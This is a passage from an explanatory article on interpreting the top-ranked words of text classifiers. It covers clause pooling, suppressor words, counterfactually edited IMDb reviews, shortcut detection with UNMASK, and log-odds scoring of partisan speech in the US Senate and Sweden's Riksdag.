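The first two clauses give "wonderful" a score of 3 + 2 = 5 and "ending" a score of 2. "Waste" gets −3 because the first clause requires the word to be absent. The third clause counts against the class, which takes another 4 from "waste" and leaves it at −7. A final step rescales the scores, so the top word in a list can score 1.00.

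Pooling loses some of the information in the clauses. "Ending" gets a positive score here even though it adds no votes without "wonderful". The scores also depend on the clauses' weights, not on how many reviews each clause matches.

### What an explicit loss changed

The two versions differ in how training decides which clauses to change. Under the older rule, the chance of an update depends on the class sum:

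chance of an update = |y × T − class sum| ÷ 2T

Here y is 1 for the correct class and −1 for a wrong one, and T is a threshold chosen in advance. The formula limits sums to the range from −T to T. With T at 10,000, as on IMDb, a sum of 5,000 for the correct class gives a 25% chance and a sum of −5,000 gives a 75% chance. The formula uses only the total, regardless of how much each clause contributed.

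The newer version uses an explicit loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. For IMDb this was cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Training calculates the loss twice for each clause, once as it stands and once with the clause's output flipped between matching and not matching:

chance of updating the clause = 1 − exp(−λ × |difference in loss|)

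With λ set to 1, as it is for IMDb, a difference of 0.1 gives a 9.5% chance and a difference of 0.01 gives about 1%. Training reinforces the clause if its vote helped, and if the vote hurt, changes the clause's conditions so that it is less likely to match similar reviews. The loss also sets the weights, which can now change by small fractions instead of whole steps of 1.

Average accuracy over ten runs rose from 85.52% with the older rule to 88.61% with the improved model. The older rule overfitted badly, reaching 100% accuracy on the training reviews within the first few passes. It overfitted in all twelve configurations the researchers tried, though the best of them scored 86.2% on the test reviews, which would narrow the gap to about 2.4 points. The improved model is only slightly more accurate than the bag-of-words classifier from 2011 and much less accurate than BERT.

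The rankings changed more than the accuracy did:

| Word or pair | Older rule | Explicit loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 10 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| wonderfully | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| greene | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| fez | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| worst | −0.35 | −0.71 |
| awful | −0.24 | −0.70 |
| wayans | −0.74 | −0.43 |
| kathy long | −0.76 | −0.30 |

The lower scores for names are consistent with the reduction in overfitting. Twenty or so reviews of one well-liked film can link a name to praise, and a model that memorises its training reviews will use that link. Even so, "greene" still scored almost half as high as the top word under the new method. Because scores are rescaled within each model, the higher score for "awful" means that it rose relative to the model's other words, not necessarily that its votes almost tripled.

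Neither list contains "the" or "of", largely because Shende and colleagues removed stopwords before training. They then kept the 12,000 words and word pairs that scored highest on a chi-squared test, which measures how unevenly a feature occurs across the classes. Because the clean lists are partly a product of this preprocessing, only the order of the remaining words is evidence about the two training methods.

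The preprocessing probably also helped to create the top entry, "10 10". Removing "out" and "of" turns "10 out of 10" into "10 10", and "10/10" becomes the same pair if the software drops the slash. Shende and colleagues count the pair among the standard sentiment words, but it looks like the same leaked rating that Ebert and colleagues found.

### Poor lists from good classifiers, and the reverse

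The older rule produced much stranger lists on AG News, a dataset of news articles in four classes. For Sci/Tech, "nasdaq" ranked first with a score of 1.00, while "nasa" scored −0.59. For Sports, "analyst", "device" and "phone" scored at least 0.79, and "coach" only 0.10. "Falluja" and "mosque" ranked high for Business, while "economy" counted against that class. With cross-entropy, the Sci/Tech scores changed to 1.00 for "nasa" and 0.06 for "nasdaq".

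The classifier behind the older lists was right on 88.94% of the test articles, against 89.74% with cross-entropy, although someone who saw only those lists would expect it to be useless. Shende and colleagues conclude that the new model's interpretations are more accurate, but pooling may explain part of the difference. A clause containing "nasdaq" might have so many other conditions that it hardly ever matches an article, and its full weight would still go into the score.

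The opposite happened on GoEmotions, a collection of short comments with 28 emotion labels. The top words for grief were "die", "mourn" and "RIP" under every training method, but both versions with an explicit loss had an F1 of 0.00 for grief, meaning they correctly identified no cases. A comment can have several labels, and the model assigns a label only if its class sum is above zero. "Mourn" can raise the sum for grief more than any other word does and still leave it below zero. A top-word list only ranks words within a class, so it can look perfect even if the model never predicts that class.

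### Words that share a weight

Even in a simple linear classifier, a word's weight differs from its association with the class, which depends on how much more often the word occurs in that class than elsewhere. The weight depends on what the word adds to the information from the other words.

Suppose "edge" and "seat" occur only in the phrase "edge of your seat", and the best classifier adds 1.0 to a review's positive score whenever the phrase appears. The two words could have weights of 1.0 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3.0 and −2.0. The choice depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that helps to prevent overfitting. The most common form, L2, adds up the squares of the weights, which come to 1.0, 0.5 and 13 for the three pairs, so L2 favours 0.5 and 0.5. If "gripping" has a weight of 0.7, it ranks above both words, although the phrase adds more to the score.

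Another form of penalty, L1, adds up the sizes of the weights without squaring them. The penalty is the same whether one word gets all the weight or the two words share it, so one of them may disappear from the ranking. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight separately and gives both words full credit, which counts the phrase twice. Three standard methods trained on the same reviews can therefore give "seat" half the credit, none of it or all of it.

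Real vocabularies contain many overlapping words. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that, in emails from the energy company Enron, the evidence for one label was spread over more than 600 features. For that label, logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier had no words in common in their top twenties across ten runs. For another label, where one feature dominated, all the classifiers ranked it first. Brain researchers have the same difficulty with neighbouring sensors. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* (Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues, 2017) lists high correlations between inputs among the reasons classifier weights are hard to interpret.

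### Suppressor words

A word can also earn a large weight without being associated with the class at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show this with two measurements:

x1 = s + d

x2 = d

Here s is the signal that separates the classes and d is a disturbance unrelated to them. The best weights are 1 and −1, because x1 − x2 = s + d − d = s. Both inputs get weights of the same size, although x2 contains none of the signal. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that a classifier with x2 alone could do no better than chance. An input like x2 is called a suppressor because it cancels noise in another input.

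In an invented example, a reviewer of the film *Bad Santa* uses "bad" as criticism s times and mentions the title d times. The review then contains "bad" s + d times and "santa" d times.

| Review | Criticism (s) | Title (d) | "bad" | "santa" | "bad" − "santa" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
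| Positive | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

"Santa" is equally common in both classes, averaging 1.5 mentions per review. The count of "bad" cannot separate the classes by itself, because one positive review contains the word more times than one negative review does. Subtracting the count of "santa" from the count of "bad" separates them perfectly. In a ranking for negative reviews, "santa" would therefore have a weight of −1 and look like a word of praise.

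*cc-Shapley* (2026) links this effect to collider bias, in which two unrelated variables become related when a third that depends on both is held fixed. Among reviews with exactly three uses of "bad", those with fewer mentions of "santa" contain more criticism, so "santa" is informative in that group even though it isn't overall.

A suppressor can even have a larger weight than the informative input. In a second example by Haufe and colleagues, one input had a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the other 0.04. The best linear classifier gave the uninformative input twice the weight of the informative one, which raised the correlation between its output and the class to 0.92.

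Regularisation reduces this problem without solving it. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 sensors and compared the weights with the true pattern of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 without regularisation, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2. It rose to between 0.96 and 0.99 when they replaced each weight with the covariance between the input and the classifier's score:

pattern(word) ∝ covariance of [value of the word, score of the text]

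In the *Bad Santa* table, the covariance is 0.25 for "bad" and 0 for "santa". It is equal for "edge" and "seat", no matter how training divided the weight between them. Unlike the weight, the covariance shows which words tend to occur with a high score, and these can include words that the classifier ignores.

Switching to another explanation method doesn't necessarily help. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, built an artificial task with a suppressor and found that LIME, gradients and KernelSHAP all gave it a substantial score. Their method, which applies the covariance idea to the neighbourhood of a single prediction, reduced the suppressor's score to almost zero. It needs representative training data, and they tested it on images.

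A suppressor is easy to mistake for a shortcut because both look out of place in a list. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that attribution scores alone cannot distinguish them. The difference matters when deleting suspicious words, as Ribeiro and colleagues' crowd workers did with the newsgroup posts. Deleting "posting" made the newsgroup classifier better on new texts, but deleting "santa" would make the movie-review classifier worse. A simple check is to compare a word's weight with how often it occurs in each class. A suppressor can have a large weight even when it is about equally common in both classes, whereas "posting" was far more common in the atheism posts. This check would not rule out "greene" as a shortcut, since the word may well have been more common in positive training reviews simply because of the films they covered.

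## Movie reviews with words changed: testing whether the top words drive the prediction

A review can mention "horror" and still praise the film. But if most of the horror films in a collection were bad, the word will appear mainly in negative reviews, and a classifier trained on the collection will probably treat it as a negative sign. A ranking can show that "horror" goes with negative reviews or that the classifier uses it, but not whether the word ought to matter, because the counts and weights don't distinguish a genre word like "horror" from a judgment like "dreadful".

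One way to test whether the top words drive a prediction is to change some words in the review and see what happens to the label or the prediction. Researchers call the altered review a counterfactual. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of test. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the correct label, and the prediction should reverse too. An invariance test changes something that should be irrelevant to the label, and the prediction should stay the same.

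### Reviews rewritten to reverse their verdict

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDb reviews. They excluded the longest fifth of the training reviews, drew 2,500 of the rest and sent each one to two workers. The workers had to edit the review so that the opposite label fit, keep it coherent and change nothing else. Neither version was acceptable for 60 reviews, which left 2,440 pairs of original and edited reviews, of which 1,707 were for training and 488 for testing.

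Some workers swapped adjectives, changing one of the "worst" scenes in a sports film to one of the "wildest". Others changed a rating of 3 stars to 8, or put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to make praise sarcastic. Two workers editing the same review often changed different words. On average, both changed only 25.5% of the positions that either changed. An edit therefore shows one way to reverse a review's sentiment, and other words may carry sentiment too.

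Linear classifiers trained only on the original reviews gave large weights to many words with no obvious bearing on quality. "Romantic", "will", "my", "has" and "life" counted towards the positive class, and "horror", "jesus", "own", "minutes" and "script" towards the negative. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, a follow-up by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), describes "horror" as one of the most negative words and "romance" as one of the most positive. Classifiers trained on both the original and edited reviews gave such words little weight.

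Suppose 100 original reviews contain "horror", 70 negative and 30 positive. Workers have no reason to change the word when they reverse a review's sentiment, so it also appears in the 100 edited versions, of which 70 are now positive and 30 negative. The combined set has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews containing "horror", so the word no longer predicts sentiment. "Great" stays linked to positive reviews because workers often removed it from positive reviews and added it to negative ones.

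The cancellation is less clear for some words. Kaushik and colleagues write that people never edited the irrelevant words, but their list of these includes "even", one of the words workers most often added and removed. Whether "works" and "cannot" are irrelevant is also debatable, given phrases like "the film works" and "cannot recommend".

The table gives the percentage of test reviews that two of their classifiers labelled correctly.

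| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both sets together | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| About 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The linear SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the edited ones. It could still have learned something about words like "great", because an edited review keeps most of its old text, and any weight on that text pulls towards the old label, against the new words. Sarcasm and quotation marks would also be hard for a bag of words to detect. BERT lost far less accuracy, perhaps because its pretraining texts did not contain the same accidental links.

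Training the SVM on more original reviews, even eleven times as many, improved its accuracy on the edited ones only a little. Adding the edited reviews to the training data also helped on reviews from other sources. Accuracy was 87.6% on reviews from Yelp, a website for rating local businesses, and 77.1% on Amazon reviews, compared with 81.8% and 74.7% for an SVM trained on the same number of original reviews.

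Handwritten edits are slow and expensive, at about five minutes and $0.65 each. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write looser edits, which resemble the original review but can differ from it in many places. In some settings, models trained on these did better than models trained on the handwritten edits, so an edit doesn't have to be minimal to be useful as training data. Loose edits are less helpful for explaining a prediction because they don't isolate the words that mattered.

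Language models can also edit reviews to explain their own labels. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) includes an example in which a model labels a review negative for calling a film "dull, predictable". When prompted for a minimal edit that would reverse the label, the model replaces nearly everything after "The movie was". In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025), a model is prompted to list the three most important words in a review, write a version with the opposite sentiment and then reconsider the list. The resulting top words are the model's own explanation and do not measure what it computed.

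### Why a genre word gets any weight

If sentiment words decide the label, it may seem odd that a classifier would bother with genre. Kaushik and colleagues explain it with a small linear model:

x1 = b × z + own variation

x2 = c × z + own variation

y = a × x1 + noise

In a film review, x1 could be the sentiment of the wording, x2 the genre, y the label and z a shared cause of sentiment and genre, such as a low budget, if low-budget films tend to be badly made and also tend to be horror films. Genre doesn't directly affect the label, so if the classifier measures x1 perfectly, the best weights are a for sentiment and 0 for genre.

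Now suppose the classifier measures x1 with some error. If a, b and c all equal 1, and every source of variation in x1 and x2 (including the error) has a variance of 1, the best weights become 0.6 for sentiment and 0.2 for genre. As the error grows without limit, they approach 0 and 0.5. Genre gets weight because it provides some of the information about sentiment that the classifier missed in the wording. The researchers admit that matching this model to real text is speculative, but a bag-of-words classifier that misses sarcasm does seem to measure sentiment with error.

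They tested the idea by replacing words at random in the training reviews. Replacing words in the passages that people had marked as expressing the sentiment lowered an SVM's accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 points on Yelp. Replacing words in the other passages lowered it by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp. The other passages had therefore helped the SVM on IMDb and slightly hurt it on Yelp, as one would expect of shortcuts. The results did not follow this pattern when attention scores from a neural network chose the passages.

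### Matching sentences instead of editing them

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, looked for counterpart sentences already in the data instead of writing new ones. They trained logistic regression on 10,662 sentences from film reviews and took the 366 words with the largest weights. "Spielberg" and "animated" ranked high for the positive class, alongside "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". "Seagal", from the action-film actor Steven Seagal, had a larger negative weight than "failure".

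For each sentence containing a top word, they took up to five words on either side and searched for the most similar context without that word. "It's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, matched "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. "Under the direction of spielberg" matched "under the direction of kevin", and both sentences were positive. They then averaged the differences in label:

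effect(word) = average of [label of the sentence − label of its match]

Labels are 1 for positive and −1 for negative. If a word occurs in ten positive sentences and six of their matches are negative, its effect is 6 × 2 ÷ 10 = 1.2. If all ten matches are positive, the effect is 0.

Some genuine and spurious words had very similar average effects, so Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier to sort words using both the effect and measures of how close the matches were. People had labelled 174 words as genuine and 90 as spurious, with 96% agreement across the project's datasets. The word classifier reached an AUC of 0.776, meaning it would rank a random spurious word as more suspicious than a random genuine one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version trained on words from Kindle book reviews scored 0.741 on the film words, so the book labels were partly reusable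 for films.

This is good enough to produce a list for someone to check, but not to delete words unsupervised. People decided which words to label "genuine" or "spurious", and the classifier only learns to imitate their judgement. Removing more of the suspect words from the sentence classifier raised its AUC by up to 20 points on sentences where those words were misleading, such as negative sentences containing "spielberg", but lowered it by about 20 points on sentences where they had helped. The second group was larger, so the overall score fell.

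### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) would count even "wonderful" as a spurious clue. They argue in *Competency Problems* that a text's meaning comes from how its words combine, and that negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse the meaning of any word. In a dataset that tests language understanding, all labels should therefore be equally likely given any single word. They accept that "amazing" helps to classify real reviews, but object that a classifier can score well by using it without understanding how reviews express an opinion.

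To find words that break this rule, they calculate a z-statistic:

z = (p − p0) ÷ √(p0 × (1 − p0) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p0 is the share expected if the word carried no information. With two classes, p0 is 0.5. If a word occurs in 900 reviews and 60% of them are positive, then z = 0.1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 30) = 6. If a word occurs in 36 reviews and 75% of them are positive, then z = 0.25 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 6) = 3. The rarer word ranks first by share, but the more common word ranks first by z because the evidence for its smaller imbalance is stronger.

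Function words can therefore rank highest. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis. The classifier decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). "For" and "to" had the highest z-statistics for the neutral class, and "there" had the highest for entailment. Models had learned such imbalances. When the input was a single word, a neural network gave the associated class a probability 8 to 15 points higher, on average, for words with high z-statistics than for words with low ones. One-word inputs are unnatural, though, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

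Collecting more data doesn't remove a word's imbalance. If people discard a fraction r of the negative texts containing "amazing", the word's positive share settles at 1 ÷ (2 − r), or 67% when r is a half. Quadrupling the number of texts doubles z but leaves this share unchanged. Editing the texts reduces the imbalance only under certain conditions. In one set of edited IMDb reviews, where every edit reversed the label, the imbalances were about as large as in the originals. This fits the "horror" example, in which a word that was 70% negative becomes 70% positive, and the imbalances cancel out only when the original and edited sets are combined. Gardner and colleagues recommend reversing the label in about half of the edits.

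Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all correlations between words and labels alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews, "pizza" because the reviewers like it. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Reviewers who dislike pizza are also much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult, so the correlation with "pizza" is the one likely to fail on new data.

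A word can also matter without being correlated with the label at all. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four texts:

| Text | Label |
| --- | --- |
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

In a dataset of four reviews, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once in each class, so every z-statistic is 0 and a ranking by association would be empty. Yet changing "good" to "bad", or "very" to "not", always reverses the label. Eisenstein proves for a small grammar that words can affect the label without being associated with it. He also shows that such a balance would be rare in practice, because writers would have to use negation exactly as often as plain statements in both classes.

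The four texts also show why balanced words don't guarantee understanding. A classifier could memorise that "very good" is positive and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing word pairs as well would prevent this, but Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing to learn. They also think a classifier should have default meanings to fall back on when the context gives little information. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that many features researchers call spurious do affect the label, so a model should not ignore them.

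Eisenstein has the better case for top-word lists, because a rule that flags "amazing" and "horror" equally can't help anyone decide which of them to worry about. Gardner and colleagues' stricter standard makes more sense for building a test of language understanding. Eisenstein concludes that finding harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject, so no formula applied to word counts can do it alone.

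### Edits that remove a pattern and keep the label

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate much of the search for shortcuts. Their system works in five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads batches of training texts without labels. It proposes superficial patterns that shouldn't be needed for the task and writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Another model checks the code, and the system merges near-duplicates.
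3. Statistical tests keep patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. The ten with the best combined score for strength, coverage and precision go forward.
4. The system checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the pattern counts as exploited.

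The last step is an invariance test, which makes edits that should not change the label, whereas Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked their workers for edits that did. On MNLI, another natural language inference dataset, the test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining. The table shows five of the patterns. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of the label are three times as high when the pattern is present.

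| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change in probability (points) | Confirmed for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
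| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio was the only one that failed the test for both models, which is weak evidence that the strength of a correlation is a poor guide to how much a model uses it. The test of this pattern had only 27 distinct examples and about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed in BERT.

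The edits are imperfect too. In a text about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one knows" with "cannot" and "unknown", which removed the listed negation words but kept the negation. The system also removes several patterns at once when they occur together, so the measured change can overstate the effect of any one of them.

### Why none of the sentiment patterns counted as a shortcut

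Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same procedure on BERT classifiers for IMDb and for SST-2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews. GPT-4o was told to avoid patterns that the task requires, but the ten that remained on each dataset were almost all lists of sentiment words. On IMDb they included "stupid", "crap", "sucks" or "terrible" (odds ratio 6.67) and "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful" (5.26). One IMDb pattern requires both "favorite" and a negative word such as "no". Its code searches for the letters of the negative word anywhere in the text, so "know" counts as a match, and a long review will nearly always meet the negative-word condition.

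Eight of the IMDb patterns and five of the SST-2 patterns occurred often enough to test, and none counted as exploited. On average, removing a pattern lowered the probability of its label by 0.67 points on IMDb and 0.26 points on SST-2.

The result shows that BERT does not need words like "terrible" when the rest of the review says the same thing, but it may still use them when they are present. The edits had to keep the label, so a negative review still had to sound negative, even though the instructions forbid swapping a listed word for a near-synonym. Suppose that "the acting is terrible" becomes "the acting made me wince" and BERT gives both versions a 95% chance of being negative. It may have relied heavily on "terrible" in the first version and just as heavily on "wince" in the second. An average IMDb review also has about 230 words, and many of the unlisted ones can carry the same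 opinion.

Ravuru and Srivastava explain the result in two ways. In the main text, they say that sentiment words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures, which seems right. In an appendix, they say that the models have learned to ignore these correlations, but edits that keep the sentiment do not show this. Another of their experiments also makes this second explanation hard to believe. When they erased the directions in BERT's internal representation that corresponded to the eight patterns, accuracy on IMDb fell from 92.07% to 72.22%. Erasing these directions removes far more than a few words, but the classifier clearly depended on sentiment information.

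The result also does not show that sentiment classifiers are free of shortcuts. The scoring favours patterns that are strong and common, so an actor's name is unlikely to score highly. The ten patterns did not include "horror" or the ratings left in many IMDb reviews. The sentiment tests used one model and one training run. A person checked 100 of the system's edits and found that 94 had kept their label, but none of the 100 came from the sentiment data.

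The reviews with reversed sentiment supply some of the missing evidence. The BERT classifier that Kaushik and colleagues trained on about 19,000 original reviews labelled 88.3% of the edited ones correctly, which would be very unlikely if it ignored the words the workers had changed. *UNMASK* uses a different classifier, but if the two behave alike, their predictions usually change when an edit reverses the opinion and barely change when an edit only rewords it. A classifier that judges sentiment properly should do both, so "terrible" can belong at the top of a negative list even if deleting it from a long review barely affects the prediction.

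## Speeches by political party: how the scoring formula decides whether stopwords appear

A single word such as "terrible" can identify a negative review, but few words identify a speaker's party as clearly, because politicians on all sides talk about taxes, jobs and women. Parties differ mostly in how often they use a word. Depending on the formula for comparing those rates, the top-ranked words can be mostly stopwords such as "the" and "of", odd words such as "Chinese", or words that summarize the dispute.

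### Abortion speeches in the US Senate

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, compared several scoring formulas on Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. They wanted to describe how party affects language, and each senator's party was already known, so they did not train a classifier. They removed punctuation, converted the text to lowercase and reduced words to their stems, which are shown here as full words.

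Subtracting one party's word counts from the other's made "the", "of" and "and" Republican words, simply because Republicans spoke more on the topic. The difference in proportions corrects for this by using each word's share of all the words a party spoke. The log-odds ratio compares the same shares as a ratio:

difference in proportions = p(R) − p(D)

log-odds ratio = log[p(R) ÷ (1 − p(R))] − log[p(D) ÷ (1 − p(D))]

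p(R) is the word's share of Republican speech and p(D) is its share of Democratic speech, so a positive result marks a Republican word. The last row of the table uses a corrected version of the log-odds ratio, explained below.

| Formula | Among the top Democratic words | Among the top Republican words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in proportions | to, my, and, for, women | the, of, not, be, that, you, it, a, baby |
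| Log-odds ratio | bankruptcy, Snowe, ratify, confidential, church | infant, admit, Chinese, industry, 40 |
| Log-odds with an informative Dirichlet prior | women, woman, right | baby, child, alive, infant, brutal, brain |

The difference in proportions picks up the main contrast, with Republicans talking about babies and Democrats about women, but its lists contain many function words. Each word in the log-odds row occurred in only one party's speeches, which makes the ratio infinite. Adding a small amount to every count avoids the infinities but still leaves rare words at the top. Textbook tf-idf has the same problem when there are only two "documents", one per party, because any word both parties used gets an idf of zero.

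Some of the obscure words are related to abortion. "Bankruptcy" came up because of an amendment to stop people who protested at abortion clinics from escaping fines by declaring themselves bankrupt, but it is still odd that it ranks as the most Democratic word in the debate. The rankings of words that both parties used can be just as odd. The odds of a Republican saying "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for "baby".

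Ranking by difference in proportions puts stopwords at the top, and ranking by log-odds ratio puts rare words there, because those are the words whose scores vary most by chance under each formula. Suppose each party spoke 100,000 words and "the" made up about 6% of them. Chance would typically shift the difference in proportions for "the" by about 0.11 percentage points, which is more than the entire share of most words. For a word that Republicans used seven times and Democrats once, the typical shift is only 0.003 points. On the log-odds scale, the typical shift is about 0.02 for "the" but 1.07 for the rare word, enough to almost triple the odds ratio or cut it to about a third.

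The usual remedies don't address this cause. A stop list would delete "her", which Monroe and colleagues consider almost certainly political in this debate. It would also leave "Senate" on the Democratic list, where it ranks high only because it is common. Requiring words to appear a minimum number of times tends to fill the top of the list with words that barely qualify.

### Log-odds with a Dirichlet prior

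The corrected formula starts by pretending that each party has already spoken an extra batch of words, in which every word has its normal share of Senate speech on all topics. This batch is the prior. It pulls the two parties' rates towards each other, most strongly when a word has few real uses compared with its count in the batch. The formula then divides the log-odds ratio by its standard error, a measure of its typical chance variation:

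α = α0 × the word's share of all Senate speech

δ = log[(y(R) + α) ÷ (n(R) + α0 − y(R) − α)] − log[(y(D) + α) ÷ (n(D) + α0 − y(D) − α)]

variance ≈ 1 ÷ (y(R) + α) + 1 ÷ (y(D) + α)

z = δ ÷ √variance

Here y is the number of times a party used the word, n is the party's total word count, α0 is the size of the extra batch, and α is the word's count in that batch. Monroe and colleagues set α0 to 500 words per party per day.

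In an invented example, each party speaks 100,000 words and the batch adds another 500,000. "The" occurs 6,300 times in Republican speech, 6,000 times in Democratic speech and 30,000 times in the batch. The formula gives:

- δ = log(36,300 ÷ 563,700) − log(36,000 ÷ 564,000) = 0.0088
- variance = 1 ÷ 36,300 + 1 ÷ 36,000 = 0.000055
- z = 0.0088 ÷ 0.0074 = 1.2

"April" occurs 7 times, once and 50 times:

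- δ = log(57 ÷ 599,943) − log(51 ÷ 599,949) = 0.111
- variance = 1 ÷ 57 + 1 ÷ 51 = 0.037
- z = 0.111 ÷ 0.193 = 0.6

The next table adds "baby", with 270 Republican uses, 50 Democratic uses and 25 in the batch.

| Word | Difference in proportions (points) | Log-odds ratio | z without prior | z with prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | **0.300** | 0.05 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| baby | 0.220 | 1.69 | **11.0** | **10.6** |
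| April | 0.006 | **1.95** | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Dividing by the standard error is enough to put "baby" first, but without the prior, "the" still scores above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the Senate speeches, "the", "of", "not" and "be" also stayed too prominent until Monroe and colleagues added the prior. Words such as "alive" and "brutal" then replaced them on the Republican list.

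The prior keeps the z-score of "the" low only when the batch is large compared with the real speech. If both parties in the example spoke ten times as much at the same rates, the z-score would rise from 1.2 to 7.5. Monroe and colleagues found that their prior had almost no effect on topics with far more speech, such as defence after the Iraq war began. A high z-score shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference may still be small and unrelated to politics.

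The formula also treats every word as an independent draw. Seven uses of "April" in one senator's speech count the same as one use by each of seven senators, so its variance estimate is probably too low for words that cluster in a few speeches.

Monroe and colleagues judged the lists mainly by whether they made political sense, so it is not surprising that their recommended method produces sensible lists. Speeches congratulating home-state sports teams were a more independent check, since party should hardly matter there. For these they used a related method whose prior sets most differences to exactly zero, and only a handful of words kept very small differences, such as "football", which was slightly Republican. On abortion, the same method kept "kill", "baby" and "procedure" for Republicans, and "women", "decision" and "family" for Democrats.

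### A classifier for Swedish speeches

Saynova and colleagues wanted to know which words a BERT classifier relied on to tell apart speeches by the Social Democrats and the Moderates, the two main parties in Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag. They used debates from 1993 to 2018, dropped speeches of fewer than 50 words, which were mostly procedural, and balanced the two classes. They also blanked out most references to parties and politicians, because naming an opponent reveals the speaker's party.

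BERT identified the party of 78.44% of the test speeches. Logistic regression on single words was almost as good, at 76.94%, and adding word pairs and triples did not help. Its predictive words included the Swedish for "unemployed" and "sick", along with the stopword for "also". Two people who tried the task on 100 speeches got 58% and 56% right. Someone guessing would get 58 or more right about one time in fifteen, so this small test doesn't show that either person could do better than guessing.

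To list the words behind BERT's decisions, Saynova and colleagues used four steps:

1. Run LIME, which estimates each word's effect from altered copies of a text, on the correctly classified speeches from a separate set of 2,000. Keep the ten top-scoring words from each speech.
2. Pool the words by the sign of their scores. With two classes, a score against the Moderates is a score for the Social Democrats. A word can end up in both pools.
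3. Drop words that occur in two or fewer speeches and sort the rest by one of two scores.
4. For the top words, show every use with the 20 words before and after it.

Removing rare words left 1,456 Moderate words and 1,334 Social Democratic words in the pools. The last step shows how speakers used a word. In one Social Democratic passage containing "labour market policy", the speaker calls for a new policy of this kind and more spending on training, which fits the party's programme. From the word alone, a reader could not tell whether the speaker supported or opposed such a policy.

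### Two ways to sort the same words

The first sorting score, normalised LIME, divides the sum of a word's LIME scores by how often the word occurs in the explained speeches:

score(word) = sum of the word's LIME scores ÷ number of occurrences

The second uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model learned from general Swedish text. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the embeddings in a pool vary most, and each word's score is its position along that direction. Saynova and colleagues found that the direction ran from political terms to more general words.

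| Party and score | Top five | Bottom three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderates, normalised LIME | left-wing government, poverty alleviation, benefits dependency, of peace, able to work | as, one (*ett*), one (*en*) |
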